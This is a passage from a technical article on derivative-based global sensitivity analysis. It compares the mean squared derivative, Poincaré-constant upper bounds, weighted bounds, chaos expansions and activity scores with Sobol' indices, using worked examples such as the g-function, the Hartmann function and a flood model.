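For a normal input, the constant is the variance, so the bound is exact for linear effects. Hermite polynomials replace the cosines, and $\nu$ multiplies the variance of each one by its degree instead of by $\pi^2k^2$. A centred quadratic valley is a Hermite polynomial of degree 2, so its bound is only twice the true index, compared with six times for a uniform input.

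Sobol' and Kucherenko tested the normal version on Oakley and O'Hagan's function of 15 independent normal inputs, which adds up linear terms, sines, cosines, squares and products of pairs of inputs. The bound was 1.00 to 1.26 times the total index. It was this close partly because a product such as $x_1x_2$ is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so it adds no error to the bound. The test provides little evidence about screening, because even the least important input had an index of 0.059, so a 5% threshold would not have removed any inputs.

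Some distributions have no finite constant. Suppose an input lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the output is 0 in the lower interval and 1 in the upper one. The slope is zero wherever the input can be, so $\nu$ is zero, but the output still varies. Heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values are fairly common, have no finite constant either.

Mapping the input onto $[0,1]$ by its quantiles does not solve the problem, because it changes the slopes but not the total indices. Roustant and colleagues give the example of $x_1+x_2$ with two normal inputs. In the original units, the bound for each input is exactly ½, which is the true index. After the mapping, $\nu$ is infinite, because equal steps in probability become very large steps in the input near the tails.

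Their main contribution is a way to find the smallest valid constant for almost any distribution on a bounded interval. They write the density as $e^{-V(x)}$ and look for functions that satisfy

$$g'' - V'g' = -\lambda g$$

and are flat at both ends of the interval. The constant is $1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the smallest positive value of $\lambda$ for which a solution exists. For a uniform input, $V'$ is zero, the solutions are the cosines from the proof above and $\lambda_1$ is $\pi^2$. For most other distributions, they solve the equation numerically.

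The solution belonging to $\lambda_1$ is the only shape for which the bound is exact, and it is provably strictly monotonic. So for these distributions, the bound always overstates the importance of an input with a non-monotonic effect, even with the best possible constant.

The gain over earlier constants can still be large. Roustant and colleagues recomputed the bounds for a simulator of the river Vienne in France, which predicts the water level during a flood from 37 uncertain inputs. An earlier study had used 20,000 sample points and found that 32 of the inputs had bounds close to zero. The other five were:

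| Input | Total Sobol' index | Bound, older constant | Bound, best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel friction, profile 11 | 0.456 | | 0.625 |
| Channel friction, profile 12 | 0.016 | | 0.029 |
| Slope perturbation, profile 11 | 0.293 | 1.844 | 0.288 |
| Slope perturbation, profile 12 | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| River discharge | 0.239 | 1.504 | 0.235 |

The friction inputs are uniform, so the best constant was already known. The slope perturbation at profile 12 now passes the 5% test. Two of the new bounds are slightly below the index they should exceed, which the paper attributes to sampling error.

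### Weighting the slopes

A different way to tighten the bound is to count slopes differently depending on where they occur. For a uniform input, Kucherenko and Song give

$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} \le \frac{1}{D}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i(1-x_i)}{2}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The weight is ⅛ in the middle of the range and falls to zero at the ends. We can derive it from the formula that expresses the total index as half the mean squared difference between pairs of outputs:

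1. Fix the other inputs and draw two random values of $x_i$. The difference in output is the integral of the slope between them.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that difference is at most the distance between the two values times the integral of the squared slope between them.
3. Average over all pairs. The squared slope at a point $t$ counts only when $t$ lies between the two values, and it is then multiplied by their distance. This multiplier averages $t(1-t)$.
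4. Halve the result, as the pair formula requires, and average over the other inputs.

A slope near the middle of the range gets the most weight because it lies between more pairs of points. If the slope is constant along $x_i$, step 2 is an equality, so the bound is exact for linear effects.

In the three-input example, the weighted bounds are 0.188, 2.4 and 14.8. The bound for $x_1$ is now exact. The bound for $x_2$ has halved but is still three times the true index, and the bound for $x_3$ has barely improved. The weighted bound isn't always tighter, because its weight in the middle of the range, 0.125, is larger than the plain bound's $1/\pi^2 \approx 0.101$. For one input of the Hartmann function, the true index is 0.398, the plain bound is 0.540 and the weighted bound is 0.550.

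Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, generalise the idea. For nearly any strictly monotonic shape $g$ with mean zero, they construct a weight that makes the bound exact for effects of that shape:

$$w_g(x) = \frac{\int_x^b g(t)\,\rho(t)\,dt}{\rho(x)\,g'(x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the input and $b$ is the upper end of its range. For a uniform input, a straight line recovers the weight $x(1-x)/2$. The method also gives bounds for some heavy-tailed distributions that have no ordinary Poincaré constant.

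The analyst usually doesn't know the shape in advance, so Heredia and colleagues estimate it. They use a sample of 150 points to fit a monotonic curve to the average effect of each input, then compute the weight from that curve. On the test function $x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3^3 + x_4^4 + x_5^5$, these fitted weights gave the most accurate bounds and the plain version the least accurate.

The shape put into the formula must be monotonic. Putting in the valley $(x-\tfrac12)^2$, minus its mean, gives the weight $x(1-x)/6$. With that weight, the right-hand side equals the true index of $x_2$, but for a straight line it is only a third of the true index, so it is not an upper bound in general. An analyst could use this weight only after establishing that the effect is a valley, and the bound is meant to be usable without that knowledge.

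The flood model shows the same limitation in practice, because dyke height has a non-monotonic effect on cost. Heredia and colleagues obtained sharp bounds for the other influential inputs but only rough ones for dyke height. Their usual monotonic fit was flat below eight metres, which would have meant dividing by zero, so they had to use a rising line with a bend instead.

*On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the weighted bounds to dependent inputs, provided they fall into groups that are independent of each other. In the flood model, for example, the flow rate and the riverbed's Strickler coefficient form one group. With only 80 sample points and the Gaussian copula, a common model of dependence, the weighted bounds were tighter than the unweighted ones for every group and very accurate except, again, for the effect of dyke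 height on cost. With a different model of dependence, the bounds for flow rate and the Strickler coefficient were inaccurate too.

### Estimating the index itself

An upper bound uses the derivatives only through their squares, which throws away the information about where the slope is positive and where it is negative. A Poincaré chaos expansion keeps that information and uses it to estimate the total index directly. ("Chaos expansion" is the usual name in this field for writing a random output as a sum of uncorrelated terms.)

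For a uniform input, the building blocks are the cosines from the proof. If an analyst knew every coefficient $c_k$, squaring and adding them would give the variance due to the input. Step 3 of the proof shows how to get the coefficients from derivatives:

$$c_k = -\frac{\sqrt2}{k\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\sin(k\pi x_i)\right]$$

This is an average of signed slopes, like the average derivative, but each slope is first multiplied by a sine. For $x_2$ and $k=2$, the slope is negative on the left half of the range and positive on the right half, and $\sin(2\pi x_2)$ has the opposite sign on each half. The product is therefore never positive, so the values don't cancel in the average. The coefficient is 0.573, and its square is 74% of the output variance. Adding the $k=4$ term raises the estimate to 78.6%, close to the true index of 80.1%.

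With several inputs, the basis functions are products of cosines in different inputs, such as $2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(2\pi x_2)$. The total index of an input is the sum of the squared coefficients of all products that involve it, divided by the output variance $D$. No term is negative, so summing only some of them gives a lower bound on the total index, apart from sampling error.

With only $k=1$ and $k=2$, the estimates for the three-input example are 0.185, 0.740 and 0.00001. They rank the inputs correctly and are computed from the same derivatives, whose averages are 1, 0 and 0.

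The estimate for $x_3$ is so low because a fast ripple is almost uncorrelated with slow cosines. This does no harm here, but if the sine were multiplied by 2 instead of 0.1, $x_3$ would account for 82% of the variance, and the same two cosines would give it an index of only 0.0008. The analyst would at least have a warning, since the coefficients for all three inputs together would explain only 17% of the output variance.

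An ordinary Fourier series would work less well with derivatives because it is built from whole waves. Their derivatives are also whole waves, which average to zero and so cannot represent the constant slope of a straight line. The Poincaré basis includes half-waves, whose derivatives can. Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2023) prove in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* that the Poincaré basis is the only orthonormal basis whose derivatives also form an orthogonal basis, for a broad class of distributions on bounded intervals. This lets the analyst expand the derivatives in the same way as the function.

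An analyst can also estimate the coefficients from the outputs, without derivatives. Derivatives give steadier estimates when they fluctuate less than the output, as Heredia and colleagues found for their sum of powers. They would be the worse choice for a rapid ripple like the one in $x_3$, because there they fluctuate far more than the output.

The main difficulty is the number of terms: even with only two cosines and a constant for each input, a model with 100 inputs has $3^{100}$ possible products. Lüthen and colleagues use sparse regression, which selects a small number of terms that fit the data well. In their two numerical examples, the derivative-based expansions estimated Sobol' indices with less bias and variance than polynomial chaos, the standard method of this type.

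Heredia and colleagues limited the number of terms in a simpler way. They allowed two functions for the input of interest, and each product could include at most one other input. For the flood model, this was enough to estimate the effect of dyke height on cost about as accurately as the other effects, even though none of their upper bounds for dyke height had been close.

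## Where squared derivatives still rank inputs wrongly

A Poincaré chaos expansion takes more work than averaging squared slopes, so an analyst who already has $\nu$ for every input may just sort the inputs by it. In the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, $\nu$ is 1 for $x_1$, 21.3 for $x_2$ and 79 for $x_3$. Sorting by $\nu$ therefore puts $x_3$ first and $x_1$ last, even though $x_3$ contributes 1% of the variance and $x_1$ contributes 19%.

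To find the cause, divide each input's $\nu$ by the variance it contributes, alone or through interactions:

$$R_i = \frac{\nu_i}{D\,S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}}$$

We can call $R_i$ the shape ratio, because it depends on the shape of an effect and not on its size. Doubling the height of an effect quadruples both its mean squared slope and its variance, so their ratio stays the same. Since $\nu_i$ is the contributed variance multiplied by $R_i$, sorting by $\nu$ is sure to rank the inputs correctly only if they all have the same shape ratio.

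For a uniform input on $[0,1]$, the ratio varies enormously:

| Shape of the effect | Shape ratio | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 | |
| V with its point at ½ | 48 | |
| Centred quadratic, $(x-\tfrac12)^2$ | 60 | |
| Sine with $k$ full waves | $4\pi^2k^2$ | 39 for $k=1$; 15,800 for $k=20$ |
| Power, $x^m$ | $(m+1)^2(2m+1)/(2m-1)$ | 15 for $m=2$; 134 for $m=10$ |

Sobol' and Kucherenko give the values for the line, the V and the powers. The others come from dividing the mean squared slope by the variance. For the centred quadratic, these are ⅓ and 1/180, so the ratio is 60. The powers rise across the whole range, so an effect can have a high ratio without changing direction.

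The bound on the total index means the ratio can't fall below $\pi^2$, about 9.9, but it has no upper limit. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the earlier cosine result that covers many distributions besides the uniform. The $j$-th function of the Poincaré basis crosses zero exactly $j$ times, and the shape ratio is large when much of the variance comes from functions that cross zero many times.

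### How much variance it takes to overtake a line

A non-monotonic input has a higher $\nu$ than a linear one whenever the variance it contributes, as a fraction of the linear input's, exceeds 12 divided by its shape ratio. For a centred quadratic, this threshold is 12/60, or one fifth. Ranking by $\nu$ therefore wrongly places the quadratic above the linear input whenever it contributes between 20% and 100% as much variance.

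For the mean absolute derivative, the corresponding threshold was 27%, so squaring makes the over-correction slightly worse. Squaring gives extra weight to the steepest slopes, and a quadratic valley is steepest at the ends of its range. If the coefficient 8 in the three-input example were 1.9, $x_2$ would contribute 24% as much variance as $x_1$. Its mean absolute derivative would be 0.95, correctly below the value of 1 for $x_1$, but its $\nu$ would be 1.20, wrongly above the value of 1 for $x_1$. A V-shaped effect has equally steep slopes everywhere, so the threshold is 25% for both measures.

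The problem is milder for normal inputs. The ratio of mean squared derivative to variance is only twice as large for a centred quadratic as for a line, so the quadratic input ranks higher once its effect has more than half the variance of the linear one, rather than a fifth as with uniform inputs.

Fast oscillations distort the ranking far more. If the ripple in $x_3$ kept the same height, three full waves would be enough to give $x_3$ a higher $\nu$ than $x_1$, and eleven would put it above $x_2$ as well, even though its share of the variance would stay at 1%.

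### The g-function: total cancellation, perfect ranking

Non-monotonic effects do not always cause misranking. The g-function, with its V-shaped factors $(|4x_i-2|+a_i)/(1+a_i)$, defeats the signed average completely, but $\nu$ ranks its inputs correctly. A smaller constant $a_i$ makes an input more important. These are the values for the eight-input version that Kucherenko and Song use:

| Input | $a_i$ | Average derivative | Upper bound from ν | Total Sobol' index |
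|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 3.83 | 0.788 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.242 |
| $x_3$ | 4.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.0343 |
| $x_4$ | 9 | 0 | 0.0509 | 0.0105 |
| $x_5$ to $x_8$ | 99 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The bounds are all too high, and two exceed 1, but they rank the inputs correctly. They also get the proportions right, because the shape ratio is 48 for every input. The ratio does not depend on $a_i$, which Sobol' and Kucherenko call surprising. Adding $a_i$ shifts the V up without changing its slope or variance, and dividing by $1+a_i$ shrinks the V, which reduces the squared slope and the variance by the same factor.

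The inputs of the g-function also interact, since the factors multiply each other. That does no harm here either:

1. The slope with respect to $x_i$ is the slope of its own factor times all the other factors. Because the inputs are independent, $\nu_i$ is the mean squared slope of that factor times the mean squares of the others.
2. The part of the output that involves $x_i$ is its own factor, minus that factor's mean, times all the other factors. Its variance is the variance of that factor times the same mean squares.
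3. The mean squares cancel in the division, so the shape ratio of the input is just that of its own factor.

Kucherenko and Song conclude that $\nu$ can give the same ranking as the total index for linear functions and for products. For products, this requires factors of similar shape, as the steps above show. In $(1+x_1)(1+x_2^{10})$, the total index is 0.54 for $x_1$ and 0.48 for $x_2$, but $\nu$ is 1.2 for $x_1$ and 12.3 for $x_2$.

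### The counterexample of Sobol' and Kucherenko

The paper that proved the bound on the total index also contains a warning against ranking by $\nu$. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a function of four inputs, each uniform on $[0,1]$:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i-\tfrac12\right) + 50\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)^5$$

| Input | Total Sobol' index | ν |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.289 | 1.22 |
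| $x_2$ | 0.289 | 3.26 |
| $x_3$ | 0.237 | 1.0 |
| $x_4$ | 0.237 | 1.0 |

$x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally important by total index and only slightly ahead of the other two inputs, but the value of $\nu$ for $x_2$ exceeds the sum of the other three.

The interaction term causes the discrepancy. Its variance is 0.0185, about 5% of the total, and the total indices of $x_1$ and $x_2$ both include all of it. But the term has a different shape along each input. When $x_2$ is fixed, the term is linear in $x_1$ with a shape ratio of 12, so it adds 0.0185 × 12, or 0.22, to $\nu_1$. When $x_1$ is fixed, the term is proportional to the fifth power of $x_2$, which is nearly flat across the middle of the range and very steep at the ends. Its shape ratio is 122, so it adds 2.26 to $\nu_2$. The linear terms add the remaining 1 to each measure.

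Sobol' and Kucherenko attribute the discrepancy to strong non-linearity in $x_2$. The effect of $x_2$ is also non-monotonic for many values of $x_1$. At $x_1=0$, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is 1 in the middle of the range and −6.8 at both ends, so the output falls until $x_2$ is about 0.2, rises until about 0.8 and then falls again.

The other derivative-based scores are less misleading. The mean absolute derivatives are 1.02, 1.40, 1 and 1, which overstate the importance of $x_2$ by a smaller margin. The average derivatives are all 1, so they don't capture the interaction, but they do rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally.

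A small change to this example makes $\nu$ reverse the order of the inputs rather than only break a tie. If the linear term in $x_1$ had a coefficient of 1.1, $x_1$ would contribute 17% more variance than $x_2$, but its $\nu$ would be 1.43, compared with 3.26 for $x_2$.

### A smoother case

The counterexample was built to make $\nu$ fail, so it is little evidence of how often $\nu$ fails. The Hartmann function, a sum of four bell-shaped terms in six inputs, was not designed to make it fail. The first three columns below come from Kucherenko and Song, and the shape ratios are calculated from those columns.

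| Input | Total Sobol' index | Upper bound from ν | Shape ratio | Place by ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0.482 | 1.046 | 21 | 4th |
| $x_2$ | 0.398 | 0.540 | 13 | 5th |
| $x_4$ | 0.381 | 1.088 | 28 | 2nd |
| $x_1$ | 0.344 | 1.089 | 31 | 1st |
| $x_5$ | 0.297 | 1.073 | 36 | 3rd |
| $x_3$ | 0.052 | 0.196 | 38 | 6th |

The bounds rank only the least important input correctly. $x_2$ drops from second to fifth because its shape ratio is close to that of a straight line, so its $\nu$ is low relative to the variance it contributes. The four highest bounds lie within about 4% of one another, so an analyst would have little reason to trust their order. The low rank of $x_2$ is a more serious error because its bound is only half as large as theirs.

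Giving more weight to slopes in the middle of the range tightens the bound for linear effects but does not correct the ranking. Kucherenko and Song's weighted bounds rank all six inputs in the same order as the unweighted bounds.

### Thresholds and jumps

Many models contain a threshold, such as the pressure at which a valve opens. A logistic step is a smooth version of one:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1/2)/\varepsilon}}$$

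The step has width $\varepsilon$, with the output climbing from 0.12 to 0.88 over a stretch of length $4\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it more abrupt. Where the output is $s$, the slope is $s(1-s)/\varepsilon$. Integrating the squared slope over $x$ is the same as integrating the slope over $s$, from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so $\nu$ is very close to $1/(6\varepsilon)$. The variance is about $\tfrac14-\varepsilon$.

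| Width ε | ν | Variance | Shape ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 0.24 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 167 | 0.249 | 669 |

Between the second row and the third, $\nu$ grows tenfold while the variance increases by about 4%. The step in the bottom row contributes less variance than the $x_2$ valley in the three-input example, but its $\nu$ is nearly eight times as large.

This effect is monotonic, so nothing cancels. The average derivative and the mean absolute derivative are both close to 1 for all three widths, because the output rises by about 1 in total. Both measures make the opposite mistake and underrate a narrow step, scoring it the same as $x_1$, which contributes only a third as much variance.

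A sharp step also makes $\nu$ hard to estimate. If the step has a width of 0.001, a sample of 100 random points has a 37% chance of containing none within 0.005 of the threshold. In such samples, the estimate of $\nu$ averages less than 0.05, while the true value is 167. The same input can therefore rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on the sample.

If the width shrinks to zero, the step becomes a jump. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The sampled $\nu$ is therefore zero, and the formula for the bound also gives zero, even though the input might account for all of the variance.

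This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover jumps. The proof recovers the change in output by adding up the slopes, which fails if the output jumps. The condition that rules out jumps is easy to overlook because papers often state it as a requirement that the derivative be square-integrable, and a derivative of zero seems to qualify. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, avoid the ambiguity by requiring the model to belong to a Sobolev space, a class of functions that excludes jumps. They consider this requirement compatible with the physics-based models they study.

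In *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models*, Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2023) list credit risk models, insurance contracts and tree-based predictors among the many models with jumps, and warn that hidden jumps can lead to incorrect sensitivity assessments. To handle jumps, they differentiate a measure of the output's risk instead of the output itself. In the type of credit model they consider, a borrower defaults when one input falls below a threshold, and other inputs set the size of the loss.

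A simplified example with a single loan shows how $\nu$ misranks the inputs of such a model. Let the borrower default when $x$ is below 0.1, with a loss of $z$, and let both inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$. The total index is 0.97 for $x$ and 0.27 for $z$. But $\nu$ is 0 for $x$ and 0.1 for $z$, so an analyst who screened by $\nu$ would discard $x$, which determines whether the borrower defaults.

Finite differences do not fix the measure. For a jump of height 1 and a step of $\delta$, on average a fraction $\delta$ of the sample points have steps that cross the jump, and each gives a squared slope of $1/\delta^2$. The expected mean squared slope is therefore $1/\delta$, so the analyst's choice of step determines it. With a step of 0.0001, it is 10,000, but a sample of 1,000 points has a 90% chance of missing the jump and giving 0.

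The same difficulty can arise when the model is smooth and the emulator is not. Francom and Nachtsheim note that emulators built from decision trees estimate gradients especially poorly because their predictions jump.

A formula that switches between cases can still be continuous. In the flood model, the cost formula changes when the river overtops the dyke. In Heredia's version, the flood-related cost is 1 million euros on both sides of the switch, so the output doesn't jump there. The output also has a corner at a dyke height of eight metres, where its slope changes abruptly but its value does not. The bound still holds for functions with corners, as the g-function shows with its V-shaped factors.

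### Units and spread

The comparisons so far used inputs with the same range. When the ranges differ, comparing raw values of $\nu$ is a mistake even for a linear model. If a modeller switches a length from metres to centimetres, its slope falls by a factor of 100 and its $\nu$ by a factor of 10,000, while its total index stays the same.

The simplest remedy is to multiply $\nu$ by the variance of the input. If the effect is linear, dividing the result by the output variance $D$ gives the exact total index for any input distribution with a finite variance. Sobol' and Kucherenko mention the version for uniform inputs, $\nu_i/(12D)$, as a rough estimate of the total index, but they have no reliable error estimate for it and expect it to be accurate only if the curvature is negligible. In the three-input example, this estimate gives 0.19, 4.0 and 14.8, which is right for $x_1$ and far too high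 for the other two.

Multiplying by the Poincaré constant instead gives the upper bound. Both methods remove the units, but they can give different rankings when the inputs have different distributions.

In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2013) ran a test on Morris's 20-input function, giving some of the inputs non-uniform distributions. The results show what scaling can and cannot fix. The table lists seven of the ten active inputs, with the fourth column calculated from the paper's figures.

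| Input | Distribution | ν | ν × input variance ÷ D | Upper bound | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | uniform | 2,250 | 0.19 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
| 1 | uniform | 2,044 | 0.17 | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| 3 | exponential | 31,653 | 2.0 | 7.98 | 0.165 |
| 4 | Gumbel | 2,026 | 0.13 | 0.680 | 0.134 |
| 7 | uniform | 6,606 | 0.56 | 0.675 | 0.069 |
| 5 | Weibull | 4,203 | 0.23 | 1.53 | 0.055 |
| 2 | normal | 2,857 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

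Raw $\nu$ ranks input 2 above input 9, although input 2's total index is less than a sixth of input 9's. Input 2 has a narrow distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its steep slopes produce little variation in the output. Either kind of scaling corrects this ranking.

Input 4 has a linear effect at any fixed setting of the other inputs, so multiplying its mean squared derivative by its variance gives the right answer, 0.13. The upper bound is five times too high because it uses a constant that, for the Gumbel distribution, is about five times the variance. An analyst who wants a guaranteed upper bound needs the constant, but the variance is the better multiplier for a rough ranking.

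Neither method corrects the error for inputs 3, 5 and 7. The function transforms these three inputs with a curve that is steepest near zero, so their shape ratios are high, and both scaled scores rank input 3 first by a wide margin when it should be third.

Scaling also does not correct for the modeller's choice of variable to describe an input. This choice can change $\nu$ without changing the total index, as the quantile mapping of normal inputs did. For example, if the output is the side length of a square, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $\nu$ is 1 when the input is the side length and infinite when it is the area.

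### Screening, not ranking

Defenders of $\nu$ can reply to these examples that its inventors never offered it as a ranking. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that a small $\nu$ implies a small total index, but they state in the same paper's abstract that ranking influential inputs by $\nu$ can lead to false conclusions. Kucherenko and Iooss expect similar rankings only for linear and nearly linear models, and call the bounds "first useful for screening exercises". More recently, Heredia observed that analysts rarely use these measures on their own to quantify influence, and Lambert and colleagues stated that the measures cannot be used to rank inputs.

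The reply is sound where the theorem applies. In the counterexample, the Hartmann function, and the Morris test, $\nu$ overstates the importance of some inputs, but the bound never leads an analyst to discard an important one. In another test, with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that the estimated bounds stayed above the total indices except with fewer than 30 sample points. When an effect has an awkward shape, the usual error is to keep an unimportant input, such as $x_3$ in the three-input example. Jumps are the exception, because the bound does not apply to them.

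$\nu$ can rank inputs correctly, as it does for the g-function, but its value does not show whether the inputs' effects have similar shapes. An analyst can get a partial warning without more model runs by multiplying each $\nu$ by the variance of its input, summing the products and dividing by $D$. The result is exactly 1 for a linear model without interactions, about 1.5 for the counterexample of Sobol' and Kucherenko, and 19 for the three-input example. Harmless interactions can also produce a high result, but for uniform inputs a result close to 1 tightly limits how much any score can be inflated.

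When the sum is high, it is safer to use $\nu$ only to shorten the list and then estimate total indices for the inputs that remain. If screening reduces 100 inputs to ten, the standard Sobol' design with 10,000 sample points needs 120,000 model runs instead of just over a million.

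## Finite differences, active subspaces and other replacements

An analyst who uses $\nu$ only to shorten the list of inputs still has to estimate total indices for those that remain. Several newer measures are meant to improve on $\nu$. Some keep information that squaring discards, such as whether the slopes for two inputs tend to have the same sign. Others replace derivatives with differences between distant points, so that steep but narrow features have less influence.

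### The gradient outer product matrix

The gradient $\nabla f$ is the column of all $n$ partial derivatives at a point. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives an $n\times n$ table of products of slopes. Averaging that table over the inputs gives the gradient outer product matrix:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f\,\nabla f^T\right], \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

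The diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is $\nu_i$. The entries off the diagonal are new.

Take $f=(x_1+x_2)^2$ with independent standard normal inputs. The gradient is $2(x_1+x_2)$ times the vector $(1,1)$. Its average is zero, because $x_1+x_2$ is negative as often as it is positive. But the mean of $4(x_1+x_2)^2$ is 8, so

$$C = 8\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For any direction $w$ of length 1, $w^TCw$ is the mean squared slope of the output along that direction. Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector, so the eigenvalues rank these directions. Here the eigenvalues are 16 for $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 0 for $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The zero eigenvalue means that the output depends only on $x_1+x_2$, which the average gradient did not reveal. $C$ does not show whether increasing $x_1+x_2$ raises or lowers the output, because the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give the same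 products.

Statisticians use the matrix to find a few weighted sums of the inputs that predict an outcome. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, note that the matrix recovers all the relevant directions under quite mild conditions and, unlike the average derivative, doesn't need the mean slope to be nonzero. When the statistician has data but can't run the model, estimates of the matrix usually converge slowly. Yuan and colleagues speed up convergence by averaging the gradient over a normal distribution centered on each point before forming the outer products.

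In sensitivity analysis, that smoothing would have the useful side effect of suppressing sine waves while leaving the slope of a quadratic valley unchanged. A cloud with a standard deviation of one wavelength shrinks a sine wave's amplitude by a factor of several hundred million.

### Activity scores

If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the output varies mostly along their eigenvectors, which span the active subspace. Kucherenko gives an example with 100 inputs in which the output is the square of a weighted sum. Ten of the weights run from 5 to 95, and the other 90 are 1. Fixing the unimportant inputs would leave ten inputs, but the active subspace has only one dimension, the weighted sum. An emulator of that single variable gave accurate Sobol' indices for all 100 inputs.

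An active subspace describes combinations of inputs, so ranking individual inputs takes another step. Constantine and Diaz proposed the activity score for this in 2017:

$$\alpha_i(m) = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j w_{ij}^2$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the $j$-th largest eigenvalue, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of $x_i$ in its eigenvector, and $m$ is the number of eigenvectors the analyst keeps. If the analyst keeps all $n$, the sum equals the diagonal entry $C_{ii}$, which is $\nu_i$. No term is negative, so dropping some cannot raise the sum, and the activity score of $x_i$ never exceeds $\nu_i$.

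The activity score inherits the bias of $\nu$ and can add a further error. In the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, the off-diagonal entries of the matrix are zero because the inputs don't interact and the slopes for $x_2$ and $x_3$ average to zero. The eigenvectors are therefore the three input axes, with eigenvalues 79 for $x_3$, 21.3 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_1$. A common rule keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, which here means those for $x_3$ and $x_2$. The activity score of $x_1$ is then zero, although $x_1$ contributes 19% of the variance.

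The activity score $\alpha_i(m)$ still gives a guarantee for screening if the analyst adds the first omitted eigenvalue, $\lambda_{m+1}$. For uniform inputs on $[0,1]$, the total index is at most $(\alpha_i(m)+\lambda_{m+1})/(\pi^2D)$, where $D$ is the output variance. For $x_1$ this bound is 0.23, the same as the bound from $\nu$.

### Slopes between distant points

Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, replace each derivative with a difference quotient between two random values of the same input. They build a matrix from these quotients and compute scores from its eigenvectors as before. If they keep all the eigenvectors, the score is

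$$\gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f(\mathbf{x}')-f(\mathbf{x})}{x_i'-x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the point $\mathbf{x}$ with a fresh random value for $x_i$. These are the same pairs of points that define the total index. The only difference inside the average is that $\gamma_i$ divides by the distance between them.

For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ with standard normal inputs, the quotient for $x_1$ is $x_1'+x_1+2x_2$, whose mean square is 6. The output variance is 8, and $6/8$ equals the total index of $x_1$, whereas $\nu_1/D$ is 1. Yue and Ökten prove that $\gamma_i/D$ equals the total index for every quadratic function of independent standard normal inputs. This holds because the sum and difference of two independent standard normal draws are independent, so the distance between them factors out of the average.

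With uniform inputs the agreement is only partial. These are the scores for the three-input example:

| Input | Total Sobol' index | ν | Activity score, $m=2$ | Global activity score, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.188 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.801 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| $x_3$ | 0.011 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 3.8 |

The global score correctly puts $x_2$ first but still ranks $x_3$ above $x_1$. A line between two points many waves apart is nearly flat, so only pairs within about one wave of each other capture the ripple's steepness. The score therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of waves, while $\nu$ grows with the square of that number. The score also favours non-monotonic inputs less than $\nu$ does. A centred quadratic outranks a linear input once its variance exceeds 40% of the linear input's, compared with 20% for $\nu$.

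The score is less useful for screening. Two points on the unit interval are at most 1 apart, so the total index is at most $\gamma_i/(2D)$. For a linear effect, this bound is six times the true index, while the bound from $\nu$ is only 1.22 times the true index. In the three-input example, the bound from $\gamma_1$ is 1.13, which is uninformative because a total index cannot exceed 1.

If an input makes the output jump, its sampled $\nu$ is zero but its true global score is infinite, because points on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. Yue and Ökten assume a smooth function, so their theory doesn't cover jumps. Still, an estimated global score that grows with sample size is at least a safer error than a $\nu$ of zero.

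### What noise does to a small step

The main argument for global scores is that they tolerate noise. Yue and Ökten tested this on

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,z_i + 10\,(z_1z_2 - z_9z_{10}) + k\varepsilon$$

where the inputs are uniform between −½ and ½ and $\varepsilon$ is fresh standard normal noise in every run. They estimated derivatives by forward differences with a step of $h=0.001$.

Each forward difference subtracts one noisy output from another, so its noise has variance $2k^2$. Dividing by $h$ and squaring adds $2k^2/h^2$ to the expected squared slope. Noise with $k=0.01$ is tiny compared with the output's standard deviation of 5.8, but with $h=0.001$ it adds 200, which is more than any of the true values of $\nu$ (9 to 108).

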